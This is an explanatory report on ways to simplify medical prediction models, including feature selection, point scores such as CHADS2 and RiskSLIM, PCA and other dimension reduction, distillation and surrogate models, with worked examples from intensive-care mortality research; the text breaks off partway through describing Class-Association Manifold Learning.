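# Explaining medical AI by simplifying it: feature selection, dimension reduction, distillation and surrogate models

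## Complex clinical models and the ways to simplify them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of some event, such as death in hospital or a stroke within the year. Doctors have used simple ones for decades. Severity scores for intensive care, for example, date from the early 1980s. More recently, researchers have built such models with machine learning, in which a program derives the formula from the records of past patients. Some of these models, called complex models or black boxes, are so large that nobody can follow how they calculate the risk from a patient's data.

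One response is to simplify. Developers can give the model fewer variables (feature selection) or compress the variables into a handful of new ones (dimension reduction). They can also train a simple model to replace the complex one (distillation), or keep the complex model and describe it with a simple approximation (a surrogate model). All four are called explanation, but they differ in which model makes the prediction for the patient and in whether developers fitted the simple model to patient outcomes or to another model's predictions.

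### Predicting death in intensive care

*Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) uses the records of 51,598 adults who spent at least 24 hours in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Of these, 5,339 (10.35%) later died in hospital. The input is 40 numbers per patient. Thirty-six are the average, spread, lowest, highest, first and last values of six vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and three measures of blood pressure) over the first day. The other four are age, age squared, sex and the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. The output is the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital.

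To act on that probability, a ward needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With the threshold at 50%, the best model flagged only 97 of the 1,068 patients in the test group who died. At 10%, it flagged 73% of them, but fewer than one in four alarms were for patients who died.

The simplest of the five kinds of model that Karim and colleagues compared was logistic regression. It multiplies each input x by a fixed weight b, adds up the products, and turns the sum s into a probability:

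P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

The best performer, XGBoost, is harder to interpret than a model with one weight per variable, which anyone can look up. It is an ensemble of 300 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the average breathing rate above 22?) that ends in a leaf holding a number, and a single small tree is easy to read. Here each tree has up to five questions in a row, so it can have 32 leaves, and training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Calculating one patient's risk by hand would mean answering up to 1,500 questions and adding 300 numbers. Even that would not show how breathing rate affects the risk, because breathing rate can appear in any of the trees, with a different cut-off each time and in combination with different variables.

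Deep networks are worse in this respect. They pass the inputs through many layers of weighted sums, and the intermediate values usually don't correspond to anything clinicians have a name for. According to *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* (Yang, Ye and Xia, 2022), modern networks commonly have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most work on medical explanation concerns such networks. Of the 70 studies in the 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 53 used deep networks and 17 used tree-based models.

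By contrast, a point score adds small whole numbers for a few findings. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, built one with 15 variables for the same task. A 78-year-old on a ventilator whose breathing rate never fell below 18 gets 11 points for age and 9 for each of the other two findings, or 29 in total. If no other variable adds points, the printed scale gives a 1.5% risk of death. The largest of their scores used at most 82 parameters, while a random forest (another tree ensemble) used about a million.

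The point score is interpretable in the strict sense that a person can follow the model's own calculation. Researchers also use the word more loosely. Karim and colleagues call their XGBoost framework interpretable because they applied another method to the trained model to show which variables affected its predictions. This is a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after training, and it leaves the model's 300 trees as hard to follow as before.

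### Measuring the models

The C statistic, also called AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. XGBoost reached 0.803 on the test patients, so it ranked about 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 73 for logistic regression. *PULSE-ICU* (2025), a recent deep network for intensive care, reached 0.880 for death in hospital, but it used 48 hours of records, so the difference between 0.880 and 0.803 doesn't show how much a deep network adds.

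A model can rank patients well by risk and still predict risks that are too high or too low. If it is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted 20% risk of death will die. Zhu and colleagues tested SAPS II, an older point score with 17 variables, on eICU, a large American database. It ranked patients well, with a C statistic of 0.844, but only about half as many patients died as it predicted. Their own ten-variable score also had a C statistic of 0.844, and the number of deaths it predicted was close to the actual number.

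The difference in Brier score in the Boston data is also poor evidence that simple models are badly calibrated. Karim and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, of 0.211 for logistic regression and 0.080 for XGBoost. Lower is better, and predicting a 10.35% risk for everybody would have scored 0.093. Logistic regression did far worse than that, probably because the researchers gave deaths extra weight when they trained it, which pushes predicted risks up. They trained XGBoost without such weights.

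Many risk models add up the effects of their variables on a scale called log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The 15-variable point score shows why this scale is convenient. A score of 39 points means a risk of 4.7%, 53 points means 18.2%, and 67 points means 50%. These risks are unevenly spaced, but their log-odds are about −3.0, −1.5 and 0. Every 14 points add 1.5 to the log-odds, whatever the patient's starting score.

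Fidelity is how closely a simple model reproduces the predictions of the complex model it imitates, whereas accuracy is how well a model's predictions match what happened to patients. Bharati, Mondal and Podder (2023), in *A Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, suggest measuring fidelity as the share of predictions on which the two models agree. If a small tree and the XGBoost model agree on whether to raise an alarm for 94 of 100 patients, fidelity is 94%, even if both are wrong about some of those patients. When alarms are rare, this figure can overstate how well the tree imitates the XGBoost model.

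Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all patients. Karim and colleagues used SHAP, a method that splits each prediction into a baseline and one contribution per variable. Average breathing rate had the largest mean absolute contribution over the test patients (0.35), followed by age (0.27). A local explanation describes the model's behaviour for inputs close to one patient's. A rise from 18 to 24 breaths a minute might increase one patient's predicted risk from 6% to 9%, but barely change the predicted risk for a patient with different blood pressures.

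### Four routes and two questions

| Route | In the intensive-care case | Which model makes the prediction? | What did the developers fit the simple model to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Keep 15 of 49 candidate variables and drop the rest | A model that uses only the variables kept | Patients' outcomes |
| Dimension reduction | Replace 40 numbers per patient with five new ones computed from them | A model that uses the new variables | Patients' outcomes |
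| Distillation | Train a simple student on a complex teacher's predictions, then use the student | The student | The teacher's predictions |
| Surrogate | Fit a small tree to the complex model's predictions to show how it behaves | The complex model | The complex model's predictions |

Feature selection and dimension reduction simplify a model's inputs, but the model itself may still be a black box. Zhu and colleagues fed 14 selected variables to XGBoost and a random forest, as well as to simpler models. Having only 14 inputs doesn't make an ensemble of hundreds of trees easier to follow, although a clinician can at least check that the inputs make sense.

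Distillation and surrogate modelling both fit a simpler model to a complex model's predictions, and writers often confuse them. They differ in how the hospital then uses the simpler model. In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015), Che and colleagues started with a trained deep network and used its predicted probabilities, known as soft targets, as training labels in place of the recorded yes-or-no outcomes. For example, a child who survived is recorded as 0, but the network might have predicted 0.4, which carries some information about how close the case was. Che and colleagues then fitted gradient boosting trees to the soft targets, minimising the squared difference between the two sets of predictions. The trees predict risk directly from the raw patient data, so a hospital could use them without the network.

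The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the gradient boosting trees kept the deep models' performance in predicting death and ventilator-free days on data from a paediatric intensive care unit. The trees can therefore replace the deep models, but they are not obviously easy to understand. They are the same kind of model as the XGBoost model with its 300 trees, and *Demystifying the Black Box*, a review of prediction models in neurocritical care, lists plots and importance rankings alongside the tree structure as ways to interpret such models.

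A surrogate model helps explain a complex model without replacing it. The best-known method for building one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) describes it formally. LIME generates many artificial patients, most of them similar to the real one, and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a linear model to those predictions, with the nearest cases counting most. The clinician sees the linear model's weights, but the risk on the screen still comes from the complex model.

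An error in a student model gives the patient a wrong risk, while an error in a surrogate leaves the risk unchanged but gives the clinician a false idea of where it came from. A student therefore needs testing against patients' outcomes, like any other model in use, whereas a surrogate needs checking first for fidelity to the original model. The same small tree is a student if the hospital installs it instead of the network, and a surrogate if the hospital keeps the network and prints the tree in the manual.

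### Where the grouping comes from

The four routes are adapted from a scheme by Yang and colleagues, who sorted explainable AI in medicine into five categories: dimension reduction, feature importance, attention mechanisms, knowledge distillation and surrogate representations. They drew on an earlier review by Payrovnaziri and colleagues of explainable AI for electronic health records. Feature importance attaches a weight to each variable, and attention mechanisms highlight the parts of the input that count most in a network's calculation. The four routes exclude both because neither yields a simpler model. The scheme includes feature selection under dimension reduction, but this report separates them because feature selection keeps original variables, such as blood pressure, instead of computing new ones that may each combine dozens of measurements.

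Yang and colleagues name a weakness for each category. Selecting or compressing the inputs can lose a feature that matters for a particular patient. Distilled models and extracted rules, which they consider "theoretically more stable", hinder understanding if clinicians cannot grasp them intuitively. A surrogate has to describe the black box accurately, and clinicians may not understand one that is too complicated or abstract. These warnings are reasonable but underdeveloped. Yang and colleagues give no measurement to support their claim about stability, and they omit the obvious danger of distillation, that a student model copies its teacher's mistakes.

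Yang and colleagues' table of published examples is harder to defend. Under knowledge distillation they list Caruana's pneumonia model and Letham's rule lists for predicting stroke, but the researchers fitted both directly to patients' outcomes, without a teacher model. Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge this in another column, where they mark both as "intrinsic" and Che's student model as "post-hoc". They also put Ming's rules under distillation, although these approximate a complicated model in order to describe it and so belong with the surrogates. They list a study by Lauritsen as a surrogate, but it used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through a network's layers and fits no second model.

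Payrovnaziri's list had a category for intrinsically interpretable models but none for surrogates. A February 2026 article, *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, still groups methods this way. The confusion probably began when Yang and colleagues dropped the category for interpretable models and added one for surrogates, which left models like Caruana's without a category. Bharati and colleagues then adopted the five revised categories but replaced feature importance with feature selection. Jin and colleagues add to the confusion by treating LIME as a form of "model distillation". A reader who sees "distillation" in a review has to check the original study to find out whether the simple model ever made a prediction for a patient.

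Some researchers prefer alternatives to simplifying a complex model. Zhu and colleagues, including senior author and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, consider black boxes with added explanations insufficient for high-stakes medicine and would build an interpretable model from the start. Others accept some opacity and would judge a system by testing how well it works, whether or not anyone can explain it.

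## The case for fewer variables: feature selection and point scores

One way to make a risk model understandable is to use very few variables. CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), uses five, and their initials make up its name. Congestive heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or over and diabetes add one point each, and a previous stroke adds two. A printed scale converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% for 0 points to 18.2% for 6. An 80-year-old with hypertension has 2 points and a risk of 4.0%. A previous stroke would raise the total to 4 points and the risk to 8.5%.

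People favour such models mainly because doctors can work with them directly. Ustun and Rudin (2016) point out in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that users can do the sum without a computer, see how the risk would change if a finding were different, and make an informed decision to override the result. Mistakes are also easier to catch, as Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) note in *FasterRisk*. If a clerk enters a patient's age as 57 instead of 75, the CHADS₂ total is one point short, and anyone who has met the patient can see why. Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) add in *AutoScore* that every extra variable makes more work for a hospital, because staff have to find it in the local records, and that many record systems accept only regression formulas or point scores.

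Developers often aim for five to ten variables. Ustun and Rudin give that range as an example of a limit developers might set. The Framingham hypertension score, which *A universal AutoScore framework to develop interpretable scoring systems* cites as a well-known case, has seven.

### Choosing the variables

Hospital records can hold hundreds of candidate variables. Developers can discard most of them using three kinds of method: filters, wrappers and embedded selection.

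A filter tests each variable against the outcome before anyone trains a model, and keeps those with the strongest association. *RegScore* (Grzeszczyk, Szczepański and colleagues, 2025) used a filter when building a model to estimate blood pressure in the artery to the lungs, keeping only the numerical measurements that had a statistically significant relationship with that pressure. Filters are fast, but because they test variables one at a time, they can keep two measurements that carry the same information, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit, and discard one that matters only in combination with another.

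A wrapper repeatedly trains the model on different sets of variables. In recursive elimination, the program starts with all of them, removes the least useful, retrains, and repeats. Cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the patients each time for testing, shows which set did best. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Acute coronary syndrome risk prediction based on gradient boosted tree feature selection*, combined this with a ranking from XGBoost to cut 430 variables to 25. The task was to predict death within a year among patients who had undergone a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The best model reached an accuracy of 98.8%, but predicting survival for everyone would have scored 95.3%, the share of test patients who survived. Lin and colleagues also describe selecting the variables before they split the patients into training and test groups. If the test patients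 helped to choose the variables, the result is too optimistic.

Embedded selection happens during training itself. The standard example is the lasso, which chooses the coefficients b₁ to bₙ of a regression model to minimise

L(b) + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ|)

Here L(b) is the average loss, a measure of how badly the model fits. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened. The second term penalizes the size of the coefficients, and the developer sets its strength, λ. Developers usually put the variables on a common scale first, because otherwise switching a variable from metres to centimetres would change the penalty.

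The lasso can make coefficients exactly zero because it penalizes their absolute values. Moving a coefficient away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty, however small the move. If the move improves the fit by less than λ per unit, the coefficient stays at zero and the variable drops out. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients adds almost nothing for a tiny coefficient, so the variable can stay in the model. In the simplest case, the loss for one variable is ½(b − a)², where b is the coefficient and a is its value without any penalty. The lasso then moves a towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.3, coefficients of 1.4 and 0.2 become 1.1 and 0. A squared penalty of ½λb² would turn them into about 1.08 and 0.15, and keep both variables.

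The lasso often keeps more variables than a doctor would want to add up. Xie and colleagues started with 24 candidate variables for predicting death in hospital after admission to intensive care. The lasso kept 17, and a stepwise method that removes one variable at a time kept 22. In a dataset of about 31,000 admissions, even a weak variable improves the fit measurably. Developers can force a shorter list by raising λ, but this also shrinks the remaining coefficients, as when 1.4 became 1.1 above. Liu and colleagues consider that distortion a main reason the lasso makes poor point scores.

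### From coefficients to points

Turning a regression model into a point score traditionally takes three steps. Developers first divide each continuous variable into bins, such as age under 60, 60 to 74, and 75 or over. They then divide all the coefficients by a common unit and round the results to whole numbers.

Take an invented model with four yes-or-no findings, an intercept of −3.0 and a unit of 0.5:

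| Finding | Coefficient (log-odds) | Divided by 0.5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Third | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 |

A patient with only the fourth finding has log-odds of −3.0 + 0.7 = −2.3 in the full model, which is a risk of 9.1%. With points, the log-odds are −3.0 + 1 × 0.5 = −2.5, and the risk is 7.6%. For a patient with only the third finding, the points overestimate the risk, giving 18.2% instead of 16.8%. Rounding also gives the second and fourth findings one point each, although the full model gives patients with the fourth a higher risk. A unit of 0.1 would remove the rounding error, but the points would be 10, 5, 14 and 7, which are harder to remember and add.

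Xie and colleagues' program, AutoScore, automates the whole sequence. A random forest ranks the candidate variables, and the program cuts each continuous one at its 5th, 20th, 80th and 95th percentiles. It fits a logistic regression to the bins, makes the lowest-risk bin of each variable the zero point and refits. It then divides every coefficient by the smallest one and rounds the results. To decide how many variables to keep, developers plot the C statistic against the number of variables and stop where the curve flattens. They can also move the cut-offs to values that clinicians already use.

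For the intensive care patients, this produced a nine-variable score that runs from 0 to 162. Its C statistic was 0.780, against 0.778 for a logistic regression with all 24 variables. Binning allowed the score to add points for both low and high temperatures (12 below 36°C, 9 at 38°C or more, and none in the normal range), which a single coefficient for temperature could not do. But the age bins are crude. Everyone from 48 to 77 gets 14 points, while a 78-year-old gets 22. Clinicians would also need paper or a phone to add up nine numbers, some as high as 25.

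### Searching for whole-number points directly

Rounding comes after the fitting, so nothing guarantees that the rounded score is the best one available. Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, makes whole numbers part of the problem from the start. It minimises

L(b) + C × (number of variables with non-zero points)

where every b must be a whole number, for example from −5 to 5. Unlike the lasso's penalty, this one counts variables and ignores the size of their points, so it doesn't shrink the ones that stay. The constant C is the improvement in average fit that a variable must bring to earn its place. Developers can add further rules, such as between five and ten variables, or at most three age cut-offs.

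The search is difficult because twenty variables with 11 possible point values each give about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations. RiskSLIM approximates the curved loss from below with flat planes, which gives a lower limit on the loss for a whole region of combinations. If that limit is higher than the loss of the best score found so far, the program discards the region without searching it. When no region is left, it has proved that no other score within the rules does better on the training data. This is useful when a score performs badly, because developers then know that their rules were too strict and that a better search would not help. The proof can take a long time. On simulated data with 50,000 cases and 20 variables, RiskSLIM came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes but needed 234 minutes to reach it.

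FasterRisk, by Liu and colleagues, gives up the proof to gain speed. It adds variables one at a time and keeps the ten best partial models at each step, so that an early mistake isn't final. It then swaps single variables in and out to collect other models that fit nearly as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's coefficients by up to 20 different numbers and rounds them one by one, each time choosing the variable and direction that worsen the fit least. The multiplier matters because plain rounding is coarse. In the paper's example, lasso coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.47 round to 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the first variable counts no more than the second or third, and the fourth is dropped. The invented score above has a multiplier of 2, and its risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−(points − 6)/2)). The user still adds whole numbers, and only the printed scale changes.

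In Liu and colleagues' tests, FasterRisk had higher C statistics than RiskSLIM and finished within minutes. RiskSLIM hit a 15-minute limit on several datasets, and on one of them it did so for any score with more than two variables. Most of the datasets were non-medical, such as census incomes, loan applications and mushrooms. In the medical example, on breast lesions, FasterRisk produced two five-variable scores with test C statistics of 0.853 and 0.859. One gives points for an oval shape and the other for an age of 45 or over. Liu and colleagues present this as a choice for the doctor, but it also means that the data alone don't determine which variables belong in the score.

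### Score-building methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly keep the point score but change how developers arrive at it. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) uses boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, but limits each tree to one yes-or-no test, such as whether age is 70 or over. Each tree adds one amount to the score for yes and another for no. Since no test depends on an earlier answer, the program can merge trees that share a cut-off, reducing hundreds of trees to a short table. On four yes-or-no prediction tasks, the scores averaged 17 rules, compared with 41 for AutoScore, and ranked cases slightly but significantly better. On four tasks that predicted the time until an event, the difference in length was smaller, at 29 rules against 34.

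Georgantas and Richiardi's score for hospital admission with heart failure shows how readable the result can be. Smoking adds 1.1 points, and a heart that pumps out less than half its blood with each beat adds 1.9. They interpret the points as logarithms of hazard ratios, so a heart this weak multiplies the rate of admission by more than six. However, the points are decimals, which makes them harder to add mentally, and easy mental arithmetic was the original reason for using point scores.

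Meirman, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPoint*, first train a complex model, XGBoost, on all the variables and calculate each variable's SHAP contribution for each patient. For each of the most important variables, they then fit a small tree that predicts its contribution from its value, and convert the tree's leaves into points. With data on 70,000 people, a score for cardiovascular disease that used only systolic blood pressure, age and cholesterol reached a C statistic of 0.784, against 0.799 for the full XGBoost model. On the same data, FasterRisk reached 0.774 when its own tool had binned the variables and 0.594 without binning.

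SHAPoint is closer to distillation than to feature selection, because Meirman and colleagues fitted the points to the XGBoost model's contributions and did not refit them to patients' outcomes. The method assumes that a variable's contribution depends mostly on its own value. Where variables interact strongly, the same blood pressure can contribute a lot for one patient and little for another, but the score gives both patients the average contribution. Meirman and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

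All these methods reward a good fit to the data, which is not quite what a ward needs. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, choose whole-number points to maximise net benefit, a measure of how useful a model's alarms are:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

N is the number of patients, TP the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms, and p the risk at which the ward acts. A ward that acts at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for each correct one, so a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct one. If a score flags 70 patients in 1,000 correctly and 270 wrongly, its net benefit is 0.07 − 0.27/9 = 0.04, the same as correctly flagging 40 patients in 1,000 with no false alarms. Chi and Birbil add up the net benefit over ten thresholds, from 0% to 90%, and subtract a penalty for each variable.

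Across eight public datasets, four of them medical, the method showed no significant advantage in net benefit over the alternatives, even though it was designed to maximise net benefit. It was significantly better calibrated than the lasso and XGBoost, and used fewer variables than ordinary logistic regression. Eight datasets are too few to detect small differences, so the idea may still be sound, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

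*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that even small whole-number points are too complicated, because adding 5 and subtracting 3 under pressure makes errors more likely. Its system, AgentScore, builds checklists in which every item is worth one point. A language-model agent (GPT-5 in the main tests) proposes items such as a ratio of two measurements or a decline over time, using summary statistics but no individual records. A fixed program then rejects any item that predicts the outcome too weakly or overlaps too much with one already accepted. A second agent removes items that make no clinical sense. A third assembles the checklist, and the program tests it on patient data.

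One of the resulting checklists predicts death in cystic fibrosis. It gives one point each for a fall of at least 15% in lung function from the five-year best, lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value, lung function at or below 30%, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30% also meets the 50% criterion and gets two points, so the choice of items gives very low lung function double weight even though each item is worth one point.

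Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore's checklists had an average C statistic of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk, 0.66 for RiskSLIM and 0.72 for AutoScore. When a language model wrote the checklists without the data checks, the average fell to 0.59. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also showed 18 clinicians pairs of scores and told them to assume that both performed equally well. In 81% of the comparisons, the clinicians preferred to deploy AgentScore's checklist over FasterRisk's score. The language model is far more opaque than anything else in this group of methods, but it takes no part in calculating a patient's risk, so a doctor can read the finished checklist without knowing where the items came from.

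### What a short list leaves out

Selection methods score a variable by how much it improves predictions on average, which puts variables that matter a great deal to only a few patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for everyone and has room for one more variable. A rare finding, present in 5 of 1,000 patients, raises the risk to 40%. A common finding divides the patients into two equal halves with risks of 3% and 7%. Adding the rare finding lowers the average loss by about 0.0028, while adding the common one lowers it by about 0.0043. The method therefore selects the common finding, and the model still greatly underestimates the risk for the five patients with the rare one.

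Feature selection does sometimes keep rare findings. Lin and colleagues' 25 variables include a history of kidney failure, which only 26 of their 2,702 patients had. Six of those 26 died, a far higher rate than in the group as a whole. But a bedside score with only seven variables might well have left it out. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues accept that scores "cannot capture all nuances of individual patient trajectories" and leave the rest to clinical judgement.

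A short list of variables makes it easy to see what a score leaves out. A doctor who uses CHADS₂ can see that it doesn't include kidney disease, and can raise the risk estimate for a patient who has it. With a model of 400 variables, the doctor would not know whether the estimate already accounted for the disease. This is an advantage of the shorter list, but CHADS₂ doesn't show how far to raise the estimate, and the doctor may raise it too much.

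Testing a score by changing its inputs also has a limit. In Meirman and colleagues' table, a systolic pressure of 140 adds 10 points and one of 125 adds 2. A doctor can see from this how the score compares two patients, but it doesn't mean that a drug that lowers one patient's pressure from 140 to 125 will lower the risk by the same amount. Georgantas and Richiardi likewise warn that their own points describe contributions to a score, not causes.

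A complex model also remains opaque when its list of variables is short, as with the boosted trees and neural networks that Lin and colleagues trained on their 25 variables. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that, with a short list, a complex model can add little accuracy over a point score. Their random forest of 100 trees reached a C statistic of 0.785 on the same nine variables as their point score, which reached 0.780. The forest with all 24 variables reached 0.809, so dropping the other 15 lost some accuracy.

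Grzeszczyk and colleagues tried to avoid leaving out what matters to individuals by choosing a different short list of findings for each patient. In the personalised version of RegScore, a deep network takes the patient's records and heart scans, picks five findings and sets their weights. Its estimates of the pressure in the lung artery were off by 7.19 mmHg on average, compared with 8.53 for a fixed list of five. Without the scans, the error was 7.60. The doctor can see the five findings and check the sum, but nobody can follow how the network chose the findings and weights, and another patient with the same five findings may get a different answer.

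## The case for fewer dimensions: components, embeddings and manifolds

Feature selection suits variables that mean something on their own, such as age or blood pressure, but not the pixels of a scan. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs, and telling a doctor that a model had kept pixel 31,407 would not help. Heart tracings and gene profiles raise the same problem. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads, each read 500 times a second, contains 60,000 numbers, and a profile of gene activity in a tissue sample can contain 20,000.

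Supporters of dimension reduction argue that such data are simpler than they look. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, one heartbeat resembles the next, and many genes switch on in groups. If real scans differ in only a few ways, a few new numbers could describe those differences. The usual illustration is a rolled-up sheet of paper, which takes up three dimensions even though two numbers are enough to give a position on it. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and manifolds can have any number of dimensions. *MAPLE* (Ahsan, Das and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) states that biomedical data with many variables often have this kind of structure. In *Manifold fitting reveals metabolomic heterogeneity and disease associations in UK Biobank populations*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted a manifold to measurements of molecules involved in metabolism to find out how participants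 in a large British health study differed.

Yang and colleagues also mention a statistical advantage. A model with fewer inputs is less likely to learn chance patterns that appear in the training patients but not in others.

### Principal component analysis

The most common method is principal component analysis (PCA). It first puts the variables on a common scale, usually by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then finds the weighted sum of the variables that varies most from patient to patient, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. The next component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Developers keep only the first few components, often stopping once these account for, say, 90% of the total variance.

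Two variables are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a clinic measures systolic blood pressure in both arms, and the standardised readings, z₁ for the right arm and z₂ for the left, have a correlation of 0.8. The components are the sum and the difference of the readings, each divided by √2:

Variance of (z₁ + z₂)/√2 = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8

Variance of (z₁ − z₂)/√2 = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2

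The total variance is 2, so the sum holds 90% of it and the difference 10%. A developer following the 90% rule would keep only the sum. But doctors treat a large difference between the arms as a possible sign of a narrowed artery. Take two invented patients from a clinic where readings in either arm average 130 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 20:

| Patient | Right arm | Left arm | Sum component | Difference component |
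|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 140 | 0.71 | 0 |
| B | 150 | 130 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The sum component is the same for both, so any model that uses it alone must give them the same risk. Discarding the difference removes 10% of the variance, but if the outcome depends only on the difference and the pressures follow a normal distribution, the model's C statistic will be 0.5.

If the outcome had depended on overall blood pressure, the sum would have been the better choice, because averaging two readings cancels some of the measurement error. PCA can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the outcome. The share of variance that developers keep is therefore no guide to how much predictive information they keep. They have to test that by comparing the reduced model with one that uses all the variables.

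*A PCA-Enhanced t-SNE Plot and Its Application* (2025) describes PCA as a common first step with gene data, used to reduce noise and identify the main sources of variation. The main source may be the patients' ages or the laboratory that processed the samples, rather than the disease. PCA also often handles curved structures and finely divided groups poorly, because each component is a weighted sum.

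Components also have to be interpreted. The sum of two arm pressures is easy to name, but a component of a gene profile has a weight for each of 20,000 genes, some positive and some negative. Researchers usually look up the genes with the largest weights, see what they have in common and name the component after that. This name is an interpretation, and two researchers may choose different names for the same component.

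A linear risk model built on components can at least be rewritten in terms of the original variables. If the model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each unit of the sum component, it adds about 0.35 for each standard deviation of blood pressure in either arm. The same calculation works for genes, but it produces 20,000 weights, so the rewritten model is as long as the one the components were meant to simplify.

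### Other methods and what they preserve

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of non-negative data X (one row per patient) by a product WH, where W and H also have no negative entries. Each row of H is a part, such as a pattern of gene activity, and W records how much of each part a patient has. The parts can only be added, never subtracted. This suits a tissue sample that mixes muscle and immune cells, because its gene activity is roughly the sum of what the two kinds of cell contribute. PCA could describe the same sample as a large amount of one pattern minus some of another, which is harder to picture. Like PCA, the factorisation aims to reproduce the data, so it can miss a faint pattern that matters for the outcome.

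Laplacian eigenmaps preserve neighbourhoods. The method links each patient to the most similar others, gives each link a weight w that is larger for closer pairs, and chooses new coordinates y to minimise

Σ w_ij (y_i − y_j)²

where i and j are two linked patients. Strongly linked patients therefore end up close together. A further condition fixes the overall spread, because otherwise the program could put everyone at the same point and score a perfect zero. The method can follow a curved surface, which PCA can't. Yang and colleagues cite its use on magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures the chemical make-up of tissue, to group brain tumours. Its drawback for explanation is that the coordinates come with no weights, so nobody can look up which chemicals moved a patient to the left.

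An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle. One half, the encoder, compresses the input to a few numbers, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error. If both halves compute only weighted sums, the best autoencoder keeps the same information as PCA, but with more complex layers it can also follow curved structures. An autoencoder preserves whatever helps to rebuild the input, which may not include the details that matter medically. A tumour of 6 by 6 pixels makes up about 0.05% of a scan of 65,536 pixels, so leaving it out may barely increase the reconstruction error.

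Researchers can also decide in advance what the dimensions should mean. Samadi, Nikulina and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o and the quest for machine learning interpretability*, did this for patients on ventilators in a German intensive care unit. They asked GPT-4o, a language model, to describe how each variable affects the risk of death, and checked the answers. A clustering program then grouped the variables by the wording of these descriptions, without using any patient measurements. A physician reviewed the six groups and named them liver failure, infection, renal failure, hypoxia, cardiac failure and mechanical ventilation. Samadi and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost model on each group and a final one to combine the six results.

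In a study of 16,018 patients, the combined model predicted death about as well as a single XGBoost model that used the ungrouped variables. A doctor can therefore see six results with familiar names without an obvious loss of accuracy, although each result still comes from a black box. The names describe the models' inputs. The liver failure model uses variables related to the liver to estimate the risk of death, so a high result isn't a diagnosis of liver failure.

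### Class-Association Manifold Learning

*Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* (2026), published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* by Yunpeng Cai's team in Shenzhen, presents an ambitious method called Class-Association Manifold Learning (CAML). It addresses the problem that undermines PCA, which is that most of the variation between patients has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Two chest X-rays differ in ribcage width, posture and exposure, and perhaps in one cloudy patch that matters for the diagnosis. CAML separates the patterns related to the decision from this individual background and simplifies only those patterns.

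Cai's group had already published a version for images, *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024). An encoder turns each image x into two codes. The class code c is meant to hold whatever distinguishes, say, pneumonia from a healthy lung, and the individual code s holds everything else. A decoder G rebuilds the image from both, so that G(c, s) ≈ x.

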